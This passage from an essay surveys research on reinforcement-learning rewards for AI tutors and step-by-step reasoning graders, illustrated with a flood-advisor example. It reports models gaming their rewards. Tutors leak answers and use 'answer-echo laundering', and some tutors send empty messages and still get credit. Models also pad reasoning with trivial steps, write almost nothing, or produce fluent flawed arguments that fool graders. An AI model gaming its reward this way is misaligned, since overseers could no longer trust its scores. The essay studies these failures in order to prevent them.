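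1. The student model tries a problem alone several times, which gives a pre-test score.
2. The tutor, an advisor whose job is to teach, explains a problem to the student or discusses it with them.
3. The student takes a test.
4. The trainer rewards the tutor for the result.

Student models are attractive because they cost less than human pupils. One of the training runs described below used about 25,600 dialogues and took 10 to 12 hours. Using a different human pupil for each dialogue, at $4 per person, would cost about $102,000. The student model also took each test 16 times, starting afresh each time, which no person could do.

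In most of these schemes the student's weights never change, so it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. It does better on the test only because it can still read text from the lesson, as in an open-book exam. What the tutor learns to do therefore depends heavily on which problem the test contains and which parts of the lesson the student can still see.

In the simplest arrangement, the learner is tested on the same problem with the advice still in view. In *WST*, Ge, Li and Huang (2025) trained small models to write instructions for larger student models. The reward was the student's average score on a problem with the instructions, minus its average score without them. This can produce useful help, which takes a different skill from solving the problem. Instructions from a much stronger OpenAI model without this training slightly lowered the student's scores on two of the three tests. But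 the reward doesn't depend on whether the student could solve the next problem without new instructions, so a flood advisor trained this way would help the official only while the town kept using it.

### Explanations a student could have followed

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, gave the teacher the solution along with the problem, so its only task was to write an explanation connecting the two. They call the result a Reinforcement-Learned Teacher. Its reward is

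reward = how likely the student finds the solution − λ × how unexpected the student finds the explanation

The likelihood score is based on the probability that the student model, given the problem and the explanation, assigns to each word of the correct solution. It is the average logarithm of these probabilities plus a small multiple of the lowest logarithm, so that the teacher's score drops if even one word remains hard to predict.

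On its own, this would reward an explanation that just repeated the solution. The penalty is meant to prevent this by comparing two predictions for each word of the explanation, one by the teacher, which is given the solution, and one by the student, which is given only the question and the explanation so far. The gap between them is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predictions agree.

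Suppose the answer is 47. A teacher that plans to open with "47" gives that word a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.01. Treating all other words as one alternative, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.99) = 3.82

A teacher might instead open with "First", a word to which it gives a probability of 0.5 and the student gives 0.3. The penalty for that word is only 0.09. The total penalty is the average over all the words plus a multiple of the largest single value. If it were only the average, the teacher could hide one large leap among hundreds of easy words.

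The penalty applies to new ideas as well as spoilers. An official who has never heard that saturated ground sheds rain would find that step as unexpected as a bare answer, though it may be the most useful sentence in the explanation. The weight λ must be large enough to discourage spoilers but small enough to let the teacher introduce something the student didn't know. Cetin and colleagues saw repetitive and overlong explanations when they got the balance between the terms wrong.

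They then ran a test closer to real learning. They trained new student models on explanations of up to 17,000 maths and coding problems, which did change the students' parameters, and gave them three tests of new problems without a teacher. They compared the explanations with tidied-up working from DeepSeek-R1, a model nearly 100 times larger than the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| What the student trained on | Smaller student (7 billion) | Larger student (32 billion) |
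|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 39.2% | 53.2% |
| Working from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Explanations from the small teacher | 49.5% | 73.2% |

The small teacher's explanations were at least as good as the much larger one's, which is impressive. But the leads over DeepSeek-R1 are less secure than they look, because one of the three tests has only 30 problems, and a single extra correct answer on it accounts for nearly two thirds of the larger student's lead.

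Another experiment gives better evidence for the reward itself. Before training the teacher with reinforcement learning, Cetin and colleagues had it write 16 explanations of every problem. They ranked the explanations by reward and trained 16 students, one on each rank. Students who got higher-ranked explanations did better, with a correlation of more than 0.89. So a quick score based on one student reading one explanation can predict how well students will later do alone, at least when the students are language models.

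A flood advisor doesn't know the outcome on the night of a storm, so it would have to explain its own forecast as if that were the solution. Training on past storms would have taught it to make any solution it was given look as if it could be reached by reasoning, even if it was wrong.

### When telling the answer pays

A tutor can also hold a conversation, which gives it many chances to reveal the answer. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained such a tutor, TutorRL, on maths problems that the student model could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time. After a dialogue of up to 16 turns, the student model tried the same problem again with the whole dialogue in view.

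In this test, the tutor's best move is to state the solution. This is answer leakage, which means giving the learner the answer where the aim was to teach the method. To discourage it, the researchers had another language model judge each dialogue for leakage and for helpfulness, and subtracted a penalty λ if any verdict was negative:

reward = student's solve rate after the dialogue − λ if a judge objects

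Suppose telling always brings the student to 100%, a judge always notices, and λ is 0.5. Telling then earns 0.5. Hinting earns more than that on a problem where good hints bring the student to 60%, but less on a harder one where they bring the student only to 30%. The penalty therefore fails on the hard problems, where the student most needs to be taught.

The researchers trained separate tutors with different penalties.

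| Penalty λ | Rise in student's solve rate | Dialogues with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 points | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave the solution away in nine dialogues out of ten. Higher penalties mostly reduced leakage, but not steadily, so chance differences between training runs probably affect leakage about as much as a small change in the penalty λ does. A penalty above 1 should outweigh any gain from telling, since the solve rate can't exceed 1. Some leakage remained even then, perhaps because the judges missed it during training. Tutors with low penalties also leaked solutions step by step, such as by asking the student "2+3=?" when that was all that remained of the problem.

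In the table, a student who copies a stated solution counts as a success, so the 36-point rise may reflect less learning than the 21-point one. The table therefore can't show which tutor taught the most, though Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe it as a trade-off between the student's success and good teaching.

### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), two of whom had worked on TutorRL, changed the test to fix this. Their method, Eduardo, has three parts.

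The test uses a new problem that needs the same method. If the lesson was about finding the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, the test might be to find the same sum for 34,034. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the new problems, and the researchers kept each one only if the same model, starting afresh, got the intended answer.

For the test, a program also replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)", so the student sees only what it wrote itself. The tutor can therefore raise the score only by getting the student to write something useful.

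Finally, each dialogue must pass two checks, and a judge model votes three times on each. The tutor must not say anything false or leave a student's mistake uncorrected, and it must not give away the solution. If the dialogue fails either check, the reward is fixed at −0.2, however well the student does.

The reward for a dialogue is

- Δ × γ, if it passes both gates and the student improved;
- Δ, if it passes both gates and the student did not improve;
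- −0.2, if it fails either gate.

Δ is the normalised gain, which is the learner's improvement as a share of the possible improvement. If the learner gets worse, Δ is the plain difference instead. The factor γ is 1 if the tutor's messages and private reasoning stay within a set length, and shrinks if either goes over. A turn twice the permitted length counts for half.

Suppose the student solves the new problem in 4 of 16 attempts before the lesson and 7 of 16 after it. The scores are 0.25 and 0.4375, so Δ is 0.1875 / 0.75 = 0.25. If the tutor was concise and passed both gates, it earns 0.25. If it handed over the solution, it earns −0.2. (The formula has a small flaw. A tutor that passes both gates but lowers the student's score from 0.5 to 0.25 earns −0.25, so it would have done better to fail a gate.)

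To find out what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, leaving out one part each time. The last column shows how often a model trained separately to rate teaching scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's reply at the same point in a real lesson.

| Version | Average gain on new problem | Solution handed over | Preferred to human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
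| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Same problem instead of a new one | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The learning gains are practically identical, but without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often. The tutor in the third row spent so long on private reasoning that 27% of its messages reached the student empty. Those messages couldn't reveal the solution, so the 13% in that row isn't evidence that the tutor held back.

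Each row comes from a single training run of a single model size, so the smaller differences may be chance. The gates' effect on how often the tutor hands over the solution is large enough to take seriously, but it also depends on how the tutor behaved before training. The largest Eduardo tutor handed over the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training.

### Why the learning gain missed the difference

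Macina and colleagues expected that a new problem and hidden words would remove the tutor's incentive to tell the answer. They did, but the tutor kept telling. Reinforcement learning acts on differences in reward between attempts. Suppose a tutor conducts four dialogues on one problem, tells the answer in two, teaches in the other two, and gets a gain of 0.25 every time. Every reward equals the average, so training changes nothing, and a model that started with a habit of telling keeps it. With the gates, the telling dialogues score −0.2 and the teaching ones 0.25. The average is now 0.025, so training makes telling less likely and teaching more likely.

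The gain was the same because the student model benefited about as much from copying a solution as from working one out. After the tutor states a solution, the student tends to write it down, and the student's copy stays visible after the hiding. During development, the tutor learned to exploit this by giving the answer and asking the student to repeat it. Macina and colleagues named this "answer-echo laundering", and the correctness gate now also rejects such dictation.

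Part of the gain also needed no teaching. The researchers saw tutors send messages with no content and get credit for the improvement the student made by itself. Two untrained tutors that gave away the answer in more than 90% of dialogues still produced gains of 0.14 and 0.19. The student takes the pre-test before seeing anything, so the gain includes any benefit from having just tried a similar problem. The river authority's trial would measure this benefit with its group that got no advice. A trainer could do the same by giving some student models a tutor that sends only blank messages. Subtracting those students' gain wouldn't change how dialogues on a given problem rank, but it would show the trainer how much of the score came from the tutor.

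TutorRL does badly on this measure. Its gain on new problems was 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the model it started from, so by this test its training did not improve transfer. The comparison is a little unfair, because TutorRL was never trained for such a test.

The case for gates that forbid telling rests on evidence about people, so it holds even if telling produces as much transfer as teaching in the student model. In one such finding, people learned more from nutrition facts when the advisor left out its recommendation. A student model can copy out a solution without effort and use every word of it a moment later, while people who do that often remember little. The gates compensate for this difference, and no amount of data from the same student model would have revealed the need for them.

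### Gates, penalties and what counts as giving the answer away

A tutor will still do what a subtracted penalty discourages whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. A gate removes the gain altogether. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a gate, replacing the whole reward with a fixed penalty if a judge objected. Leakage fell to 5.3%, but the student's solve rate rose by only 12.6 points, because their test still rewarded exactly what the gate forbade. In Eduardo the test doesn't reward what the gate forbids, and one setting worked for tutors of four sizes.

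Gates also have drawbacks. A tutor that lets one detail slip in its last message gets the same −0.2 as one that dictated everything. If every attempt at a problem fails the gate, they all score the same and the tutor learns nothing from that problem.

They are most useful where one kind of failure is so serious that no other merit should offset it. In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor to lead groups of simulated medical students through a case by asking questions. In early experiments they rewarded the tutor when the group reached the right diagnosis, and it learned to reveal the diagnosis early. When they rewarded friendliness, it softened or omitted corrections, even after a student had made a dangerous inference.

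Their final reward adds up separate scores for the tutor's questions, its analysis of each student, and medical accuracy and safety. If the score for accuracy, safety or basic format is negative, the final reward is −15 regardless of the other scores. This veto applied to 8–12% of attempts early in training and to less than 2% later. When the researchers removed the veto, the tutor's safety rating dropped from 8.26 to 6.92 out of 10, but its rating for teaching strategy barely moved (8.33 to 8.30), so a trainer who looked only at the teaching rating would have missed the drop in safety.

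Any gate also needs a definition of giving the answer away. *PEARL* (2026), which trains tutors to teach by questioning, includes stating the answer, supplying key calculations, and doing the student's central reasoning. Eduardo's gate rejects a tutor that names the key method before the student has tried anything, even as a question. "What do you get when you factor out x?" fails because it gives away the method, factoring out x. The tutor may name a method after the student's attempt or demonstrate it on a different example.

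A leakage rate means little without the definition of leakage behind it, because the definition can change the figure greatly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model TutorRL was trained from, leaked the solution in 29% of dialogues. Macina and colleagues, using stricter rules and a different judge, reported 93% for the same model. The two teams may also have given the tutor different instructions, which could explain part of the gap.

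A gate against giving the answer may suit a tutor, but it can be plainly wrong for an advisor. When the water is rising, the official needs to hear "close the road". The town could use the gate only in drills on past storms and turn it off during real storms. Or the advisor could always give tonight's forecast with reasons, and the trainer could test the official on a different road in a different storm, where tonight's answer wouldn't help. The gate for correctness should stay on in both cases.

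### How independent work disappeared

Eduardo's reward specifies no teaching techniques except those the gates forbid, so changes in the tutor's habits show what the reward favoured. Macina and colleagues classified the largest tutor's messages before and after training.

| Kind of message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding question | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to justify something | 9.0% | 21.8% |
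| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying an answer | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Encouragement | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Because of the gates, the trained tutor explains less and supplies answers less often, but the gates don't require it to ask for justifications. It probably learned to ask for them because this makes the student write out its reasoning, which is all the student can see in the test. In one lesson, the student had to say which of two number sequences was arithmetic. The untrained tutor explained that one sequence kept adding 2 and the other kept multiplying by 2. The trained tutor asked what the key difference was, and the student gave the same explanation.

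The rate at which the tutor set work for the student to do alone fell to 0.0%. Good teachers gradually withdraw their help, but the benefit comes over several problems. Each of Eduardo's lessons covers one problem and is followed immediately by a test. Struggling alone can't help the student in time for that test, so the tutor stopped asking for it.

This is an awkward result for a reward meant to produce people who can manage without the tutor. A flood advisor trained in the same way would never suggest that the official predict alone whether tonight's road will flood and discuss the prediction afterwards. To reward such a suggestion, the trainer would have to extend the lesson over several storms and test the official at the end. The advisor would then receive fewer rewards for the same computing time, and it would be harder to tell which message earned them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues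 also say that a delayed test on new problems would be a better measure of learning, but leave it to future work.

Written instructions can produce some of the same habits, and they cost less than reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of simulated lessons with a different student model, the largest Eduardo tutor scored 0.44 out of 1 for demanding rigorous thinking, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 0.48. When the researchers added the benchmark's marking criteria to each model's instructions, Claude's score rose to 0.92 and Eduardo's to 0.67. A designer should try plain instructions before using reinforcement learning, and treat the result as the baseline that training has to beat.

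### Do simulated students stand for people?

None of the teams that trained these tutors tested what people could do alone afterwards. The closest was a study by He and colleagues, in which 200 medical students used several tutors and rated them. *ClinTutor-R1* got the highest average rating, 8.61 out of 10, compared with 8.42 for OpenAI's o3. But students can rate a tutor highly without learning much from it, and the researchers call for longer trials to measure lasting gains.

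The case for these rewards therefore depends on how well student models imitate people. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 1,900 real online lessons between human tutors and middle-school pupils. They gave each simulated student a real lesson up to a certain point, had it write the pupil's next message, and compared this with the pupil's actual message. The simplest simulation was GPT-4.1 with instructions to act like a student, adapted from the ones Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had used.

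| How closely the simulation matched the pupil | GPT-4.1, instructed | Best version trained on real lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message | 50% | 68% |
| Right or wrong when the pupil was | 59% | 58% |
| Same mistake, when the pupil made one | 2% | 8% |

The bottom row matters most for teaching. When a real pupil made a mistake, the instructed model made the same one about one time in 50. Training on real lessons quadrupled the rate to 8%, which is still very low. (The 8% comes from a different trained version than the other two figures.) The test is strict, since the same pupil might make a different mistake on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues didn't measure how well a human teacher would have predicted the mistakes. Even so, a tutor that trains on such a simulated student practises correcting mistakes that pupils don't make.

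Eduardo's designers did not instruct their student model to seem confused, so its mistakes are real. But an 8-billion-parameter model's mistakes may not be the ones a child would make. Macina and colleagues also point out that their student does not have a human learner's limited memory or moods. It never skips a problem because it is fed up, whereas people in one experiment skipped one problem in five once their AI help was gone.

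Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, tried to build better simulated students from records of real ones. They first trained a small model on many people's records in a subject, then made a separate copy for each of 60 people and trained it further on that person's answers. They measured fidelity, which is how well the simulation reproduces the person's answers, and responsiveness, which is how often it changes a wrong answer to the correct one after some guidance.

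| | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 | Fidelity: StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

In chess, StudentSim correctly predicted a particular player's next move 52% of the time. Maia2, a program that predicts the moves of players at a given strength, was correct 45% of the time, but it can't take advice as input. The gains in fidelity for English and mathematics were small.

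Responsiveness is harder to interpret, because a higher score isn't necessarily more realistic. The measure compares the simulation with the correct answer, not with what the person did after hearing the advice. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so there was no human response to compare with. If a simulated student takes up 91% of all guidance in chess but real players take up only half, a tutor trained on the simulation will learn to say things once and move on. Training does require a student that responds to advice, since one that ignores it gives every tutor the same score. But the student should respond at the same rate as real people, and measuring that rate requires records of people before and after real advice.

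Yang and colleagues also trained a tutor with their general chess student, the version not yet trained to copy individual players. The tutor commented on a player's bad move, the simulated student chose again, and a chess program scored the improvement. Competitive players then rated comments from three tutors without knowing which tutor had written each one.

| Tutor | Comments with no misleading error | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Fit to the student (1–5) |
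|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor is clearly the best of the three, but the better student may not be the reason. Its reward also included two penalties that the GPT-5.4 version lacked, one for misdescribing the board and one for departing from the intended teaching style. These correspond closely to the first and third columns, which contain the largest improvements. The researchers argue that the penalties work only because they draw on StudentSim's internal workings, which GPT-5.4 doesn't expose. That is a practical advantage of a model the trainer controls, but it doesn't show that more lifelike students make better tutors. A StudentSim reward without the penalties would have tested this.

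The test in this loop used the same position the tutor had just discussed, with the comment still visible, so the tutor would earn as much for naming the best move as for explaining it. The players rated the comments but didn't play afterwards to test whether their own chess had improved.

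## Paying for each step of the reasoning

A trainer can use a post-test to reward an advisor for what its lesson achieves. The trainer can also reward the reasoning itself by having a grader mark every step, which researchers call process supervision. People can do the marking, but training needs far more marks than they can supply, so the usual grader is a process reward model, a model trained to score steps.

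Suppose the official wants to know how high the river will be at noon. The gauge reads 40 centimetres at midnight, the river is rising by 5 centimetres an hour, and a crew will open a sluice that lowers it by 20 centimetres. The right answer is 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 centimetres. The advisor also answers 80, but only because it makes two mistakes that cancel.

| Step | What the advisor writes | Mark for the step alone | Mark for the work so far |
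|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Midnight to noon is 12 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The river rises 12 × 5 = 50 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 + 50 = 90 cm | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | The sluice takes off 20 cm, which leaves 80 cm | 0 | 0 |

Outcome-based reward gives full marks because the final answer is right. A step grader gives two marks out of four if it judges each step alone, or one out of four if it counts everything after the first mistake as wrong. The difference matters to an official who reuses the working, because on a road with no sluice, the mistake in step 2 would make the forecast 10 centimetres too low.

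To train on these marks, the trainer needs a value for each step. The standard formula adds up the marks from that step to the end:

value of step t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−t} r_n

Here r_t is the mark for step t, n is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later marks count for less. Those marks are included because an early step, such as looking up the groundwater level, may deserve credit for making good later steps possible. With γ = 1 and each step judged alone, the four steps above have values of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Step 2 is wrong but still gets a point because step 3 follows correctly from it. Training then compares these values with those from other attempts and makes the better steps more likely.

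### From word problems to step graders

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of reward for language models. It used grade-school word problems. In one, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. A model rewarded only for final answers correctly said that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its working included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

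Human raters checked the reasoning steps behind 200 correct answers from each model. Each model had generated 96 solutions to every problem and submitted one, chosen by majority vote in the first two rows below and with a grader's help in the last two.

| How the model learned | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Copying human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
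| Reward for final answers, plus a grader to choose | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Copying human solutions, then reward from a step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one rewarded for answers had faulty working much more often. The exact figures are uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 12.4% figure would be 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and 22.8% if only one had to.

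The lowest rate of faulty working was 3.4%, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier model. Surprisingly, it came from using a grader trained only on whether final answers were right. The grader's scores matched human marks for steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that models find it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. If so, a trainer can get something close to step marks without paying people to mark steps, at least in arithmetic, where a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. The researchers warn that other subjects may differ.

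OpenAI tried the idea on a larger scale six months later. Its researchers collected 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in math solutions, and their model solved 78% of a sample of hard problems. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) also claims that the method has a safety benefit, because it trains a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans".

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that step graders worked well for choosing among finished solutions, but successful uses in training remained rare. When a grader chooses among 96 solutions, its mistakes matter only if one of the 96 happens to trigger them. In training, the model writes many thousands of solutions, and the reward reinforces whichever ones the grader overrates.

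### Keeping the answer in charge

Recent methods therefore tend to tie the marks for steps to the final answer. The simplest method multiplies the mark for the steps by the mark for the answer. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward of 1 only if the answer was right and a checking model also judged the derivation sound, so the river calculation above would earn 0.

They compared this with rewarding answers alone. Averaged over seven tests, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 37.1% to 41.7%, and one with 14 billion improved from 43.2% to 47.1%. However, the larger model fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on one of the seven, a broad test of graduate-level knowledge. These results are good evidence that not rewarding lucky guesses can make a model more accurate. The tests scored only final answers, so they don't measure whether the model's reasoning became sounder.

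In a benchmark that the same researchers built, the checking model caught only 45.9% of the solutions that reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. But the researchers had kept only solutions on which this model gave inconsistent verdicts, so the model probably catches more in ordinary training.

Multiplying the step marks by the answer reward doesn't help when every attempt is wrong, because all the rewards are then 0. *VeriGate* reports that a small model got every attempt wrong on 46% of the problems in one training set and 83% in a harder one. Its method uses step marks only when every attempt is wrong, and rewards answers alone when some attempts are right and others wrong.

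In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) score the reasoning steps on every question but limit the reward a wrong solution can get from them. They reduce each wrong solution's step score by the average for all wrong attempts at the same question, and leave the scores of correct solutions unchanged. In one example, a model had to find the largest possible value of a fraction involving four positive numbers. It assumed that all four were equal and got 0.75, when the right answer is about 0.81. The working was tidy, and the grader gave it a step score of 0.736. Since the wrong attempts averaged 0.643, the solution kept only 0.093.

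With this rule, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of a standard set of mathematics problems. One trained on answers alone solved 69.7%, despite making twice as many attempts at each training question.

Some reasoning, such as a mathematical proof or advice about which of two flood defences to build, has no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to list the flaws in a whole proof and then score it 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. At first they rewarded the grader only for matching an expert's score, so it could earn the reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. They therefore trained a checker to judge whether the listed flaws existed, and multiplied the grader's reward by the checker's score.

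The model that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assessment

Suppose a proof has a gap and deserves a score of 0.5. A model that admits the gap and describes it correctly earns 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 for its assessment, a total of 0.62. If it claims the proof is perfect, it earns at most 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition on which the best human scored 90. It wrote and checked many proofs for each problem. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

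The self-assessment may be the part of this scheme most worth copying for AI advisors. An official can't check every step of a flood forecast before the river rises, but could check the groundwater estimate if the advisor wrote, "The weakest part of this forecast is my estimate of the groundwater."

### When right answers hide wrong steps

Marking each step is worth the extra work only if right answers often come with bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two tasks in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On a standard set of mathematics problems, models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid working. The other task was to say which of two pieces of writing people would prefer, and why. On this task, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26.1% of its right verdicts, and a model with 7 billion parameters did so with 44.2%.

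In one case, a model correctly chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution. It said both were accurate but the chosen one was better organised. A human reviewer had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

The researchers explain the gap by the number of possible answers. A blunder in a calculation can lead to any number, so it rarely leads to the right one, whereas a blind guess between two options is right half the time. The figures for critiques may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted a critique as sound only if its main points matched a human reviewer's, but a good critique can make different points. The low rate in mathematics doesn't hold everywhere. In *PRIME*, experts found flawed derivations behind right answers in 17.0% of responses to university-level science and mathematics questions.

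The flood advisor answers yes or no, so its forecasts resemble the preference task. A trainer can reduce lucky guesses by asking the advisor for the peak water level in centimetres and working out the yes or no from that. People who train models on mathematics already do something similar when they drop true-or-false questions or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also tested two ways of marking critiques on 49 examples. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it judged a critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human reviewer's. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 73% to 92%. These results support scoring a rationale against the hydrologists' account of a flood.

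### Padding, empty text and fluent mistakes

If the reward is the sum of the marks for each step, an advisor can increase it by adding trivial steps. The flood advisor could add "Noon comes after midnight" and gain another point. Rewarding the share of correct steps doesn't solve this, since adding four trivial truths to the river calculation would raise its score from 2 out of 4 to 6 out of 8.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* tested a reward based on the share of steps that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than one and a half times the reference length. A very small model trained this way got 63.7% of test problems right, compared with 53.8% for one rewarded only for answers. But its solutions differed most from the reference length, and only about 10 of the 45 examined were logically well formed, compared with 18 for the model rewarded only for answers. Giving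 the final answer a tenth of the weight raised the number of well-formed solutions to 27 and lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. These counts are rough because they cover only 45 problems, but they suggest that even a small reward for the answer helps keep the steps coherent.

Cheng and colleagues saw an extreme form of padding. Their grader gave high marks to opening remarks about how to approach a problem and low marks to mistakes in the solution. When the researchers summed these marks, the model learned to write the remarks and leave the problem unsolved, and training collapsed almost at once. They fixed this by giving the whole solution the mark of its worst step, so that extra steps couldn't raise the mark. Training then needed about 30% as many updates to match the results of rewarding answers.

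Rewarding a model by its worst step creates the opposite incentive, because text that claims almost nothing contains no mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hard competition problems, with a step grader's score as the only reward. One of their two graders scored by the worst step, and the model learned to write almost nothing. The other scored by the last step, and the model learned to write elaborate, flawed arguments. Scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while fewer than 4% of the answers were right, and the researchers attribute 43% of the rise to style. A model this small would have failed most of these problems anyway, so training may not have made its mathematics worse, but it did make the grader's score useless as a sign of whether an argument was sound.

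Using a model to grade each step can also teach mannerisms. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its step grader often drifted into an informal habit of thinking out loud, perhaps because the grader scored self-questioning as care. The researchers' method instead uses a program to check the facts stated in each step. This avoids rewarding tone, and it removes the grader, which had added about 25% to training time. Someone training an AI flood advisor could use such a program to check claims like "the gauge read 212 centimetres at six o'clock", but not a claim about why the river is rising.

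Careful marking instructions can discourage padding too. *VersaPRM* (2025) separates correct steps that are useful from those that are redundant, and marks a step as bad if a reader would need a lot of effort to verify it. A trainer could give no reward for the redundant steps.

### Blind spots that pass to the advisor

A grader's mistakes do the most damage when they all concern one subject. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models 814 times to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0.5 and a wrong answer earned 0. Another language model often judged the answers.

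One judge accepted only answers to which it assigned a probability above 98%. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer 96%. Of the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously got right, including ones that had never come up in training, but it still named the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused capitals right, so training had not erased this knowledge.

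To test whether those 12 verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the verdicts, this time using a more lenient grader. The model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. Isolated errors did much less harm. When a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model repeated it on that question but hardly ever on others. A judge's preference for long answers, however, spread to new questions in all eight runs where the researchers tested it.

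The model's accuracy and overall refusal rate looked normal, so the usual monitoring would have missed the loss. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss, because all five had the same doubt.

These judges marked short answers, so step graders may behave differently. But a similar loss in the reasoning would be even harder to notice. If a grader tended to reject steps about groundwater, the advisor might stop mentioning groundwater and base its explanations on rainfall. Its forecasts could stay accurate while the official never learned why wet weeks are dangerous. Before training, the trainer should run the grader on steps that hydrologists have approved and count its rejections by subject. After training, the trainer should count how often each subject still appears in the rationales.

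More generally, rewarding or punishing what a model writes in its visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative about how the model reached its answer. This problem is covered in a later section.

### Correct steps and a listener who learns

Scoring each step of an AI advisor's reasoning should at least protect listeners from learning false reasons. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, false reasons made people's explanations worse. But people given correct reasons learned no more than people given only answers, so removing false steps may prevent some harm without teaching anyone much.

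A step can be correct and still useless to the official. The 400 lines of simple arithmetic from the first section would earn full marks for correctness. So would "Saturated catchment, so the runoff coefficient is near 1", which a hydrologist can follow but the official can't. The steps may also be in the wrong order, because a derivation puts its conclusion last, while an official with ten minutes needs the conclusion first and then the one fact that decides it. If a grader marks only correctness, a version the official could use scores no higher than these. The next section covers one remedy, which is to choose a grader who knows less.

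Uesato and colleagues expected step rewards to help human understanding, because such rewards favour steps that people can follow, but listed this among the untested benefits. No published study appears to have tested it since. Researchers have measured whether step rewards make models more accurate and their reasoning sounder, but not whether people who read that reasoning can do more on their own afterwards.

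The closest evidence is about reasoning from models in general. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated several kinds of written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning was the best for training other models, but people found it the hardest to understand and the most tiring to read. They preferred short reasoning produced by a fixed procedure, which was correct at every step but least useful for training them. Presentation also seems to matter. *ReTrace* (2025) turned a model's raw reasoning into a structured, interactive diagram, which 18 participants understood better and found less tiring than the raw version. Both studies are about how readable the reasoning was, not what people learned from it.

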